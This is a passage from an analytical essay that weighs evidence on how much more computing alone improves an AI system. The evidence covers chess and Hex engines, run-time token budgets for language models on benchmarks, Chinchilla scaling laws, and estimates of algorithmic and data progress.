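The figure of 60 points per doubling comes from the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When they planned its hardware, they expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) quotes their estimate and compares it with the record of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, when each tenfold increase in computing was accompanied by a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. But programmers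 also found better methods in that time, so some of that gain came from software.

Running an old program on a new machine separates the effect of better hardware from that of better software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, an online post, does this with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Between 2013 and 2021, the speed at which a good desktop processor could run Stockfish rose from 10 million to 78 million positions a second, or about three doublings. Eight times the computing made the 2013 version, Stockfish 3, 189 points stronger, which is 63 points per doubling. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computing, or five doublings, to match the 2021 version, which had eight more years of work on the software.

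These two results don't fit together perfectly. On a rating list that includes many programs, the versions were 379 points apart. The first three doublings closed half of that gap and the last two closed the other half, which would mean the gain rose from 63 points per doubling to 95. The experimenter tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences. In the Stockfish team's own tests, the same two versions were 631 points apart.

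An earlier attempt ran a much older program, Rebel 6, on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 games to a current version of Stockfish, so the experimenter could not tell how much the faster machine had helped. The same post reports that extra working memory adds only a few rating points to Stockfish, and that a 140-terabyte library of solved endgames adds about 50, which is less than Stockfish gains from one doubling of speed.

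*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) provides a more controlled test. Braun's program contains a small neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, the program can run searches, each of which follows one line of play to a new position and evaluates it. Braun trained the network once, then varied the number of searches per move from zero to 100,000. At each setting, the program played 100 games against each of two fixed strengths of Stockfish 13.

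The next table gives the gains for all these cases. For Braun's program, it uses the result against whichever opponent was closer in strength.

| Evidence | Points for ten times the computing | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 (software also improved) | 242 | 73 |
| Deep Blue team's estimate | 200 | 60 |
| Stockfish 3 with 8 times the computing | 209, at the same rate | 63 |
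| Braun's program, 100 to 1,000 searches | 469 | 141 |
| Braun's program, 1,000 to 10,000 searches | 189 | 57 |
| Braun's program, 10,000 to 100,000 searches | 137 | 41 |

The gains in Braun's program shrink as it gets stronger. Part of this decline may come from how he ran the larger searches. To save time, he had the program follow 4 lines at once at the 10,000 setting and 16 at the 100,000 setting, so it had to choose each line without knowing what the others would find. But *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, based on more than 110,000 games, shows the same pattern in two other programs. Each doubling of the positions they examined added fewer points than the one before, until the gain almost disappeared. The results for the largest searches come from only a few hundred games.

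Strong players also leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit. In Braun's hardest match at 100 searches, 18 of the 100 games were drawn, compared with 56 at 100,000. A program can keep finding slightly better moves without changing the result much.

Before the gains shrink, though, more computing alone can improve a program a lot. Braun's network had a rating of 1658 without any search, a little above an average club player. It reached 2456 with 100 searches and 2925 with 1,000, higher than any human has achieved. These ratings come from games against Stockfish, so they don't correspond exactly to human ones. Still, going from 100 to 1,000 searches, about three doublings, took the unchanged program from the level of a strong master to roughly that of the best players in history, or beyond.

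This is the best evidence from any game for Bostrom's argument, but the argument depends on how steep the curve is at human level. The program passed the human range on the steep part of its curve. If it had needed 10,000 searches to match the best humans, the next three doublings would have added only about 120 points. Nobody knows how steep the curve will be for the first human-level AI.

Better software can also produce the same improvement as more computing. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that a modern version of Stockfish could play at Kasparov's level on a desktop processor from 1994, three years before Deep Blue reached that level on a supercomputer. Better chess algorithms had improved play about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing would have.

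### Training against run-time search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex because he could make the game harder in small steps by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself.

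Jones then took networks that had finished training on the 9×9 board and let them examine between 1 and 512 positions before each move. Larger searches made them much stronger, but each network's gains followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses his data, confirms that the search used in training stayed the same, so the extra strength came entirely from run-time computing. A curve fitted to the smaller searches accurately predicted the results of the larger ones.

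He also measured how well training compute and run-time compute can replace each other. A network with ten times the training compute needed about 15 times less run-time compute to play equally well. By the same rule, a program that cannot be retrained could use eight times the run-time compute to match one with about six times the training compute, or 32 times to match one with about 19 times. This works only until the program reaches its plateau.

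Jones had expected that it would take much less run-time compute to replace a given amount of training compute. His explanation for the close match is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position the program might meet. The match is encouraging for the hardware argument, because a fixed program can use more run-time compute to recover some of what it would have gained from more training.

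### Why games favour the argument

Chess has exact rules, so a program can use every extra second to check more sequences of moves. Someone designing a bridge or a drug has to rely on an approximate model of the world, and thinking longer does not remove the model's errors.

Games also have a clear goal, and programmers built search into game-playing software from the start, so more computing has an obvious use. A program without a good way to explore alternatives or recognise better answers would benefit much less.

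The Elo scale also favours the argument because it measures success against an opponent, so a tiny improvement counts if it wins more games. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains that Elo is the logarithm of another measure of strength, the Bradley–Terry score. If two players have Bradley–Terry scores of 3 and 1, the stronger should win three games out of four. At 60 Elo points per doubling of computing, this score grows with the square root of computing, so four times the computing doubles the odds of winning. Each doubling therefore adds a fixed number of Elo points but multiplies the Bradley–Terry score by a fixed factor.

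Neither scale measures how much the improvement matters outside games between programs. Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. A stronger program will still beat other programs more often, but it has almost nothing left to gain against people. Extra computing also doesn't enable Stockfish to do anything except play chess.

### Language models with larger budgets

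Language models can attempt a much wider range of work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, studied how they use additional run-time compute. Its paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reports results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

The main experiment covered six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task in five benchmarks. The researchers gave it far more tokens than most testers allow, up to 30 million per attempt. When its context grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued. It could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit another, up to 999 times. In half the attempts, the researchers told it whether each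 answer was right.

The budgets include all the tokens a model read and wrote. The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the largest one in the study. Gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which awards partial marks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Doublings | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
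| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 3.3 | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 6.3 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks using typed commands) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 9.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

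On FrontierMath, the increase in computing was almost exactly what a few hardware generations would provide. It raised scores by an average of 11.7 points, plus or minus 11. With only 12 problems, the average gain amounts to less than one and a half more problems solved. McFadyen and colleagues warn that some newer models may have seen the public FrontierMath problems during training.

Gains on the other benchmarks range from 2.8 points per doubling to almost nothing. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro added 0.3 points. That budget was already large, so most of the benefit from longer work had probably come earlier. On HealthBench, even 625 times the usual budget made hardly any difference. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the AI system that graded the answers may not have recognised better ones.

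The institute also reused results from two sets of cybersecurity tests, which included several other models. In one set, models had to find hidden pieces of text by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the researchers counted a model as still improving if it gained at least one point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is only 0.3 points per doubling, so even an almost flat curve could meet this standard.

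Newer models usually got higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks. They also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on five of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis. Their efficiency improved less consistently, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, they did not use significantly fewer tokens to solve a task.

How much a program gains from more computing depends on the program. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of their successors. An AI whose software never changed would keep whatever plateau it had. But a human-level AI might be able to use much more computing than the models in this study, so their plateaus don't show where it would level off.

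### Feedback and separate attempts

Letting models try again helped on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, but the effect of feedback varied. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to success on the other three.

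Some real work provides this kind of feedback. A programmer can often run tests, and a mathematician can sometimes use software to check a proof. Without such feedback, an AI with more computing is like the intelligence analysts who never learn whether they were right. It can produce more answers but can't identify the best one.

The scoring method also made the gains look larger than most users would see in practice. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submitted answer was correct, even without feedback. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small trial, another language model recovered much of this loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

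Many failed attempts ended long before the tokens ran out. The researchers stopped an attempt when a model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. On FrontierMath with feedback, 65 percent of attempts succeeded, 30 percent stopped because of repetition and 5 percent ran out of tokens. So in about six out of seven failures, the model had apparently stopped finding new answers while it still had tokens left. On TerminalBench, where each attempt requires more steps, 39 percent of failures ran out of tokens, so a larger budget might have helped more there.

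A fixed amount of computing can be used for one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten that shared the same total number of tokens, and counted the ten as successful if any was right. Using ten attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath the rate rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

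Separate attempts are useful only if they have enough tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro this took between 23 and 30 million. New hardware usually makes it easier to add processors than to speed up one line of thought. Tasks that benefit from many separate attempts can use the extra processors immediately, but tasks that need one long attempt benefit mainly from generating tokens faster.

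Fogelson and colleagues describe a formula that often fits the results of repeated attempts on benchmarks. If k is the number of attempts, then:

ln(success rate) = a × k^b

Both a and b are negative, so the success rate rises towards 100 percent more and more slowly as attempts are added. Suppose one attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time and b is −0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. Eight attempts would raise the success rate to 42 percent, and 32 would raise it to 57 percent. If every problem were equally hard and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would raise it to 83 percent. Real benchmarks mix easy problems with very hard ones, so after a few attempts most of the unsolved problems are hard.

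### Longer tasks and harder problems

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100 percent, so returns must diminish near the top. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a measure without this limit, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in 50 percent of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. If a model gained steadily from extra computing, its time horizon could keep rising indefinitely.

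In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord compared this measure with run-time compute. Fogelson and colleagues report that he found sharply diminishing returns from larger budgets. So the flattening isn't just because scores stop at 100 percent.

Solving more problems can be expensive when they are at the limit of what models can do. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős runs in September 2026, models solved 2 of 68 problems on a fixed budget. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, Epoch reported 5 solutions. That total combines all the models' attempts, so it doesn't show how much one model would gain from a larger budget alone.

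Open-weight models show a similar pattern on easier tasks. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of them on five sets of mathematics and science questions. Among the models that were most accurate for the compute they used, accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in run-time compute, then levelled off. It levelled off below 10^16 operations per question on school arithmetic, but only at much higher compute on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

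This study compares different models, so its curve is weaker evidence about a single unchanged program. But it does include small models that matched much larger ones by reasoning for longer. It also found that 97 percent of the models used more computing on wrong answers than on right ones. A large share of any extra computing may therefore go to questions the model still gets wrong. The long reasoning didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, since harder questions naturally take longer.

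### Why returns often follow the logarithm

In many of these results, a program improves by about the same amount each time its computing doubles, at least for a while. Its performance therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of computing. Going from one processor to two helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second step requires 1,000 more processors instead of one.

Search problems show why. A program that looks d moves ahead, with b choices at each move, has to examine about b^d positions. If it can examine C positions in total, it can look ahead by:

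d = log C/log b

Multiplying C by a fixed factor therefore adds a fixed amount to d. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* makes this point about chess, where looking one move further adds about 200 Elo points. The Deep Blue team expected the same gain from ten times the speed. The two estimates agree if looking one move further takes about ten times as much work.

How severe the effect is depends on how quickly the work grows as problems get larger. The next table starts with a computer that can solve problems up to size 40 in the time available, and gives the largest problem it could solve in the same time with more computing.

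| Work needed for size n | Original computing | 8 times | 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 40 | 320 | 1,280 |
| Proportional to n² | 40 | 113 | 226 |
| Proportional to n³ | 40 | 80 | 127 |
| Proportional to 2^n | 40 | 43 | 45 |

The last row is the case Walsh described, where each additional item doubles the work, so eight times the computing adds only 3 to n. The work grew even faster in Hex, where Jones found that each additional row of board width multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. Eight times the computing would be just enough for a board one row wider.

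A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern without any search. Suppose five tasks take a model 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens. With a budget of 1 million tokens per task, it solves one task, and each doubling adds one more. The score rises in equal steps until the fifth task, then stops. If a sixth task requires knowledge the model doesn't have, no budget will be large enough to solve it. Benchmark curves therefore depend partly on which tasks the test's designers chose.

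### Do small gains mean small effects?

Some critics argue that even very powerful AI would have limited effects. The essayist Gwern Branwen sets out their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* before replying to it. Most tasks that require intelligence, they say, become enormously harder as they get larger, so even the best possible agent could solve only slightly larger problems than other agents. The rewards would be only slightly greater, and the long-term consequences would be small too.

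The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, supposes that designing a mind takes work proportional to the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could then design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as those humans, or about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, which would produce a mind of equal intelligence with almost no work. He also points out that the calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing, while an AI could obtain more.

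His first general reply is that the theory of computational difficulty is usually about finding perfect answers in the worst case. Real problems are often easier, and a good approximation is usually enough. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the number of possible routes quickly becomes enormous as cities are added. Yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest. This is a strong objection to the critics, but most of the progress came from better algorithms, and in the hardware argument the program has to stay the same.

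Gwern's more important reply is that small advantages can have large effects. A racehorse can win by a fraction of a second, and an investor who earns one percentage point more than others every year can become very rich. He compares Magnus Carlsen's highest Elo rating, 2882, with a leading chess program's 2016 rating of 3358. The program should score about 94 percent against Carlsen in a single game and win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time.

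At 60 Elo points per doubling, a program with eight times the computing, or three doublings, would score 74 percent against its former self. If there were no draws, it would win a five-game match 88 percent of the time. With 32 times the computing, it would score 85 percent and win 97 percent of matches. A modest advantage in each decision could therefore decide a long competition, provided both sides had the same starting position and resources.

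Long tasks can also magnify small improvements. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model in which a task consists of n steps, every step must succeed, and each has a chance ε of failing. The longest task that the system completes with probability q is then about:

n = −ln(q)/ε

A system with a 1 percent chance of failure at each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Halving the failure rate doubles that length to about 138 steps, though a test of single steps would show an improvement of only half a percentage point, from 99 to 99.5 percent. The system benefits only if extra computing reduces its mistakes, and the diminishing returns that Ord found suggest that this becomes difficult. This calculation also leaves out the ability of real systems to notice and correct mistakes.

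Gwern's broadest example is the brain. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. He thinks each additional neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans still transformed the planet. This is a good reason to reject the claim that diminishing returns make intelligence unimportant. The example is weaker evidence about a program that never changes, because evolution also reorganised the brain as it grew. A factor of 113 is also nearly seven doublings, which is more than "a few generations".

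His reply therefore refutes the claim that no amount of computing could make AI powerful. But it doesn't show that 8 to 32 times as much computing would be enough, and some of his examples involve thousands or millions of times more.

### What a higher score says about general intelligence

If a model scores higher with a larger token budget, it could already do more than its score at the smaller budget showed. A model that solves a mathematics problem after 5 million tokens but not after 1 million already had the necessary knowledge and skills, and lacked only the time to use them. For someone who needs the answer, the larger budget still brings a real gain in ability, as Bostrom's argument predicts for a mind that thinks faster.

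The models in McFadyen and colleagues' study kept only what they had written during the current attempt, so the results don't show that they learned anything they could use on the next problem. A person who spent a month on a hard proof would probably begin the next one better prepared.

A gain in score is also hard to translate into a gain in intelligence. A model that improves from 60 to 72 percent on a benchmark may be solving several kinds of problems it couldn't before, or making fewer careless mistakes on familiar ones. Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice of scale can even reverse the conclusion. A model whose error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent gains less than one point on a test, yet it makes a tenth as many mistakes. That difference hardly matters for a task that needs only one correct answer, but it could matter a great deal for a system that makes millions of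 decisions without supervision.

General intelligence would require improvement across many fields, so the study by McFadyen and colleagues is a more direct test than any single score. With more computing, the same models improved far more in mathematics than in medical advice. If an unchanged human-level AI improved as unevenly, it could become far better than people in fields where it can check its own work but stay near human level in others.

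## How much would retraining on better hardware add?

An unchanged program keeps the knowledge and blind spots it got from training, however long it runs. In the looser version of the hardware argument, developers can retrain the same design on better chips, using a larger network and more data, and train it for longer.

### What more memory allows

Memory limits the size of a network. A trillion parameters (weights) in 16-bit form take up 2 terabytes, about as much as seven Rubin chips hold. Training needs at least three times that much memory if developers also keep a more precise 32-bit copy of each parameter. Memory also limits context length. At the rate in Erdil's example, a million tokens would take up 360 gigabytes, more than one Rubin chip holds.

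A longer context or a larger network could make a mind better as well as faster. Running a human mind faster would not let it weigh more causes at once, but a model with a longer context could consider much more evidence together, and a larger network could store patterns that a smaller one has no room for. Size can also make other kinds of training worthwhile. Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that training a model to reason step by step would probably have been wasted on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

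Extra capacity doesn't guarantee any of this. Models often overlook facts in long texts, and extra parameters help only if training stores something in them.

### The scaling law of 2022

Researchers can predict part of the benefit from a measure called loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

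L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network. A sets its scale, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the network grows. B and β do the same for the extra loss from having finite data.

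Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger network has to learn from fewer tokens. If C is the training compute, the lowest loss comes from choosing:

N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), and D proportional to C^(α/(α+β))

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are roughly equal, so both exponents are close to one half and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays at about 20 to 1. With ten times the computing, developers should make both the network and the data about 3.2 times larger. An influential 2020 law instead recommended a network 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times the data.

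Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using as much computing as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much data and answered 67.6 percent of a large set of exam-style questions correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

The part of the loss above E is called reducible loss. When developers divide the computing in the best way, reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The published constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, make the exponent −0.154. Ten times the computing therefore multiplies reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, and 32 times multiplies it by 0.59.

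*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the formula's constants by refitting it to 240 of the original results, recovered from a published chart. It found that the 2022 paper had rounded its constants too heavily and that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer.

| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
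| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.35 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.37 |
| Reducible loss with 8 times the computing | 27% lower | 31% lower |
| With 10 times | 30% lower | 34% lower |
| With 32 times | 41% lower | 46% lower |
| Computing needed to halve it | about 90 times | about 49 times |

Reducible loss is a small part of the total loss. By the original fit, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.92, and training with ten times as much compute would have lowered it to 1.85.

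Later work supports the rule that networks and data should grow together, but gives less reason to trust exact predictions. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered data from the 2022 paper's charts and again found that the best network size grows with the square root of computing, but with over forty times the uncertainty originally reported. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested whether the formula could predict large training runs from small ones. The formula's predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in computing widened.

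Developers also no longer follow the 20-to-1 rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model. Companies now train smaller networks on far more data, because smaller networks are cheaper to run.

A larger network also needs more memory. From the A100 to Rubin, dense 16-bit speed grew 12.8 times, which under the square-root rule justifies a network 3.6 times as large. Memory per chip kept pace, also growing 3.6 times. But memory per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year, while computing per dollar grew fast enough to justify a network 14 to 22 percent larger each year. On a fixed budget, memory could therefore limit network size before computing does.

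Retraining still leaves some computing power for running the AI faster or running more copies. A network trained with 32 times the computation would be about 5.7 times larger, so each token would take about 5.7 times as much computation. Hardware with 32 times the original computing power could therefore produce about 5.7 times as many tokens in total as the original system, if memory bandwidth kept up.

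### From lower loss to greater ability

A 30 percent fall in reducible loss does not make a model 30 percent more capable. Fogelson and colleagues connect the two with a simple model in which an answer is right only if every token in it is right:

success rate = e^(−T × reducible loss)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. With the original constants, ten times the computing would raise a success rate from 5 to 12 percent, from 37 to 50 percent, or from 90 to 93 percent. With 32 times the computing, the same three starting rates would rise to 17, 56 and 94 percent. The same fall in loss can therefore raise scores a lot on one test and very little on another. A real answer can also be correct despite a badly chosen word, so the model shows only the general shape of the relationship.

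To get around the limits of single tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 2.65. They then estimated how capability grows with training compute when the method stays the same:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

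The constant k is the gain from more computing, while b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained using the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computing adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39.

The next table gives the gain for different amounts of computing. The last column compares it with the progress of the best models, which gained about 0.55 a year from all causes.

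| Training compute | Gain in capability | Range across the three generations | Share of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Time the best models took to gain as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0.35 | 0.25–0.42 | 33% | 7.6 months |
| 10 times | 0.39 | 0.28–0.46 | 37% | 8.4 months |
| 32 times | 0.58 | 0.42–0.69 | 55% | 12.7 months |

By this estimate, retraining after three to five doublings of computing would add about as much progress as the field recently made in 8 to 13 months. Getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with more computing alone would take about 500 times as much, or nine doublings.

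Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule. The newest generation gained the least from extra computing, with a k of 0.12, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. The scale also reduces many skills to one number, although some models are better at programming and others at interpreting images.

The practical effect of a gain of 0.39 is even harder to estimate. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely tracks METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. Their formula implies that ten times the training compute would make the horizon about four times longer. Fogelson and colleagues describe a model of many-step tasks by Sinha and colleagues (2026), which implies a factor of only 1.4 if errors at each step fall in proportion to reducible loss. The fourfold estimate is probably too high for compute alone, because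 it comes from AI models whose methods were also improving. The 1.4 estimate assumes that a single error ruins the task, so it may be too low for a system that can correct itself.

### How much past progress came from hardware?

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data would have added about 0.30 to capability each year even if training compute had not grown. That is slightly more than half of the yearly gain of 0.55.

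Most of the rest came from spending more on computing rather than from getting more computing per dollar. Training compute for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, which adds about 0.24 to capability at k = 0.168. On a fixed budget, a developer's compute would have grown only as fast as computing per dollar, by 30 to 49 percent a year, which adds 0.04 to 0.07. Better hardware at a fixed price therefore accounts for only about a tenth of recent progress.

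The same data imply that software made training about six times more efficient each year, but the estimates for individual generations range from no improvement to a factor of 50. Ho's own best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.

GPT-5 shows that a model can improve a lot without a larger training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 added to doubts about continuing to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

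According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. The later gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. GPT-4o scores 1.77, which is 0.88 below GPT-5. At k = 0.168, more pretraining alone would have needed about 190 times the computing to match that gain, though GPT-5 also reasons for longer when it answers.

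Models that reason before they answer made the overall trend steeper. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the best score on its Capabilities Index, an updated version of the same scale, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not.

Introducing reinforcement learning on this scale was a change of method, but more computing can then be added without changing the method again. An AI that already used it could therefore gain from better hardware in a way that the 2022 law doesn't cover. Ho says too little information is public to estimate a reliable trend for this stage of training. Ho also cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed how steeply performance rose with computing, so there may be no single rate that applies to every method.

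### Software that needs scale

Hardware and software gains are harder to separate if some software improvements work only with enough computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier study from 2024 that Ho also led, estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It also considered changes in how strongly loss depends on network size and data, and judged their effect negligible.

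In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small models with and without various innovations and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

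The exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, which took more computing to reach. Gundlach and colleagues projected the trend to the largest training runs of 2023:

| Change | Gain in training efficiency at 2023 scale |
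|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two depend on scale, and they account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of only 10^16 operations, all the improvements together might have reduced the computation needed by a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought in a decade.

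If developers trained ever larger transformers without improving the design, their efficiency would still appear to rise by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not compared with other transformers. Some of what earlier studies counted as software progress may therefore have come from giving an existing design more computing power, which is what the looser hardware argument proposes doing.

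However, this projection extends far beyond the experiments. The transformers tested had at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 runs used at least 100,000 times more computing than the LSTM experiments. Better settings for the LSTMs could also have narrowed the gap.

New algorithms may in turn depend on new hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until developers have enough training compute to use it. If the first human-level AI had designs that needed more compute to work, a few hardware generations could bring larger gains than k implies, but nobody can tell in advance whether it would have such designs.

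### Better data and more data

Much of the remaining software progress may be progress in data, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining training recipes and public data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Using both made it about 15 times more efficient, much less than the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied.

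Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and reducing the memory and bandwidth they needed. They also suspect that selecting data carefully helps small networks most, because they have little room for useless material.

Better chips would not supply better data or the extra data a larger network needs. If the original model learned from 30 trillion tokens, then under the square-root rule a larger model would need about 85 trillion after three doublings of computing and 170 trillion after five. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028.

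The problem may be worse for mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into groups and use only some of the groups for each token. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) states that these models' need for data grows with their total number of parameters, not just the number used for each token, and that repeating data more than about twice harms their performance more than it harms that of other models.

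A data shortage would come more slowly if only the hardware improved. When training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, the data must double each year under the square-root rule. On a fixed budget, the data would need to grow by only 14 to 22 percent a year.

A larger network would help for a while even with no new data. The next table starts from Chinchilla and uses the corrected fit. It compares how much reducible loss falls when data can grow with how much it falls when all the extra computing goes into a larger network.

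| Training compute | Network and data both grow | Only the network grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 34% lower | 29% lower |
| 32 times | 46% lower | 36% lower |
| Unlimited | 100% lower | 52% lower |

The first few doublings lose only part of their benefit. But a developer who couldn't get more data would end up with a network 10 or 32 times larger, which would be expensive to run and need far more memory. The formula was also based on much smaller models than these.

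### Can AI make its own training data?

Developers already add synthetic data, which is text or other material that AI systems produce. One common method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but the most capable model has no better model to learn from.

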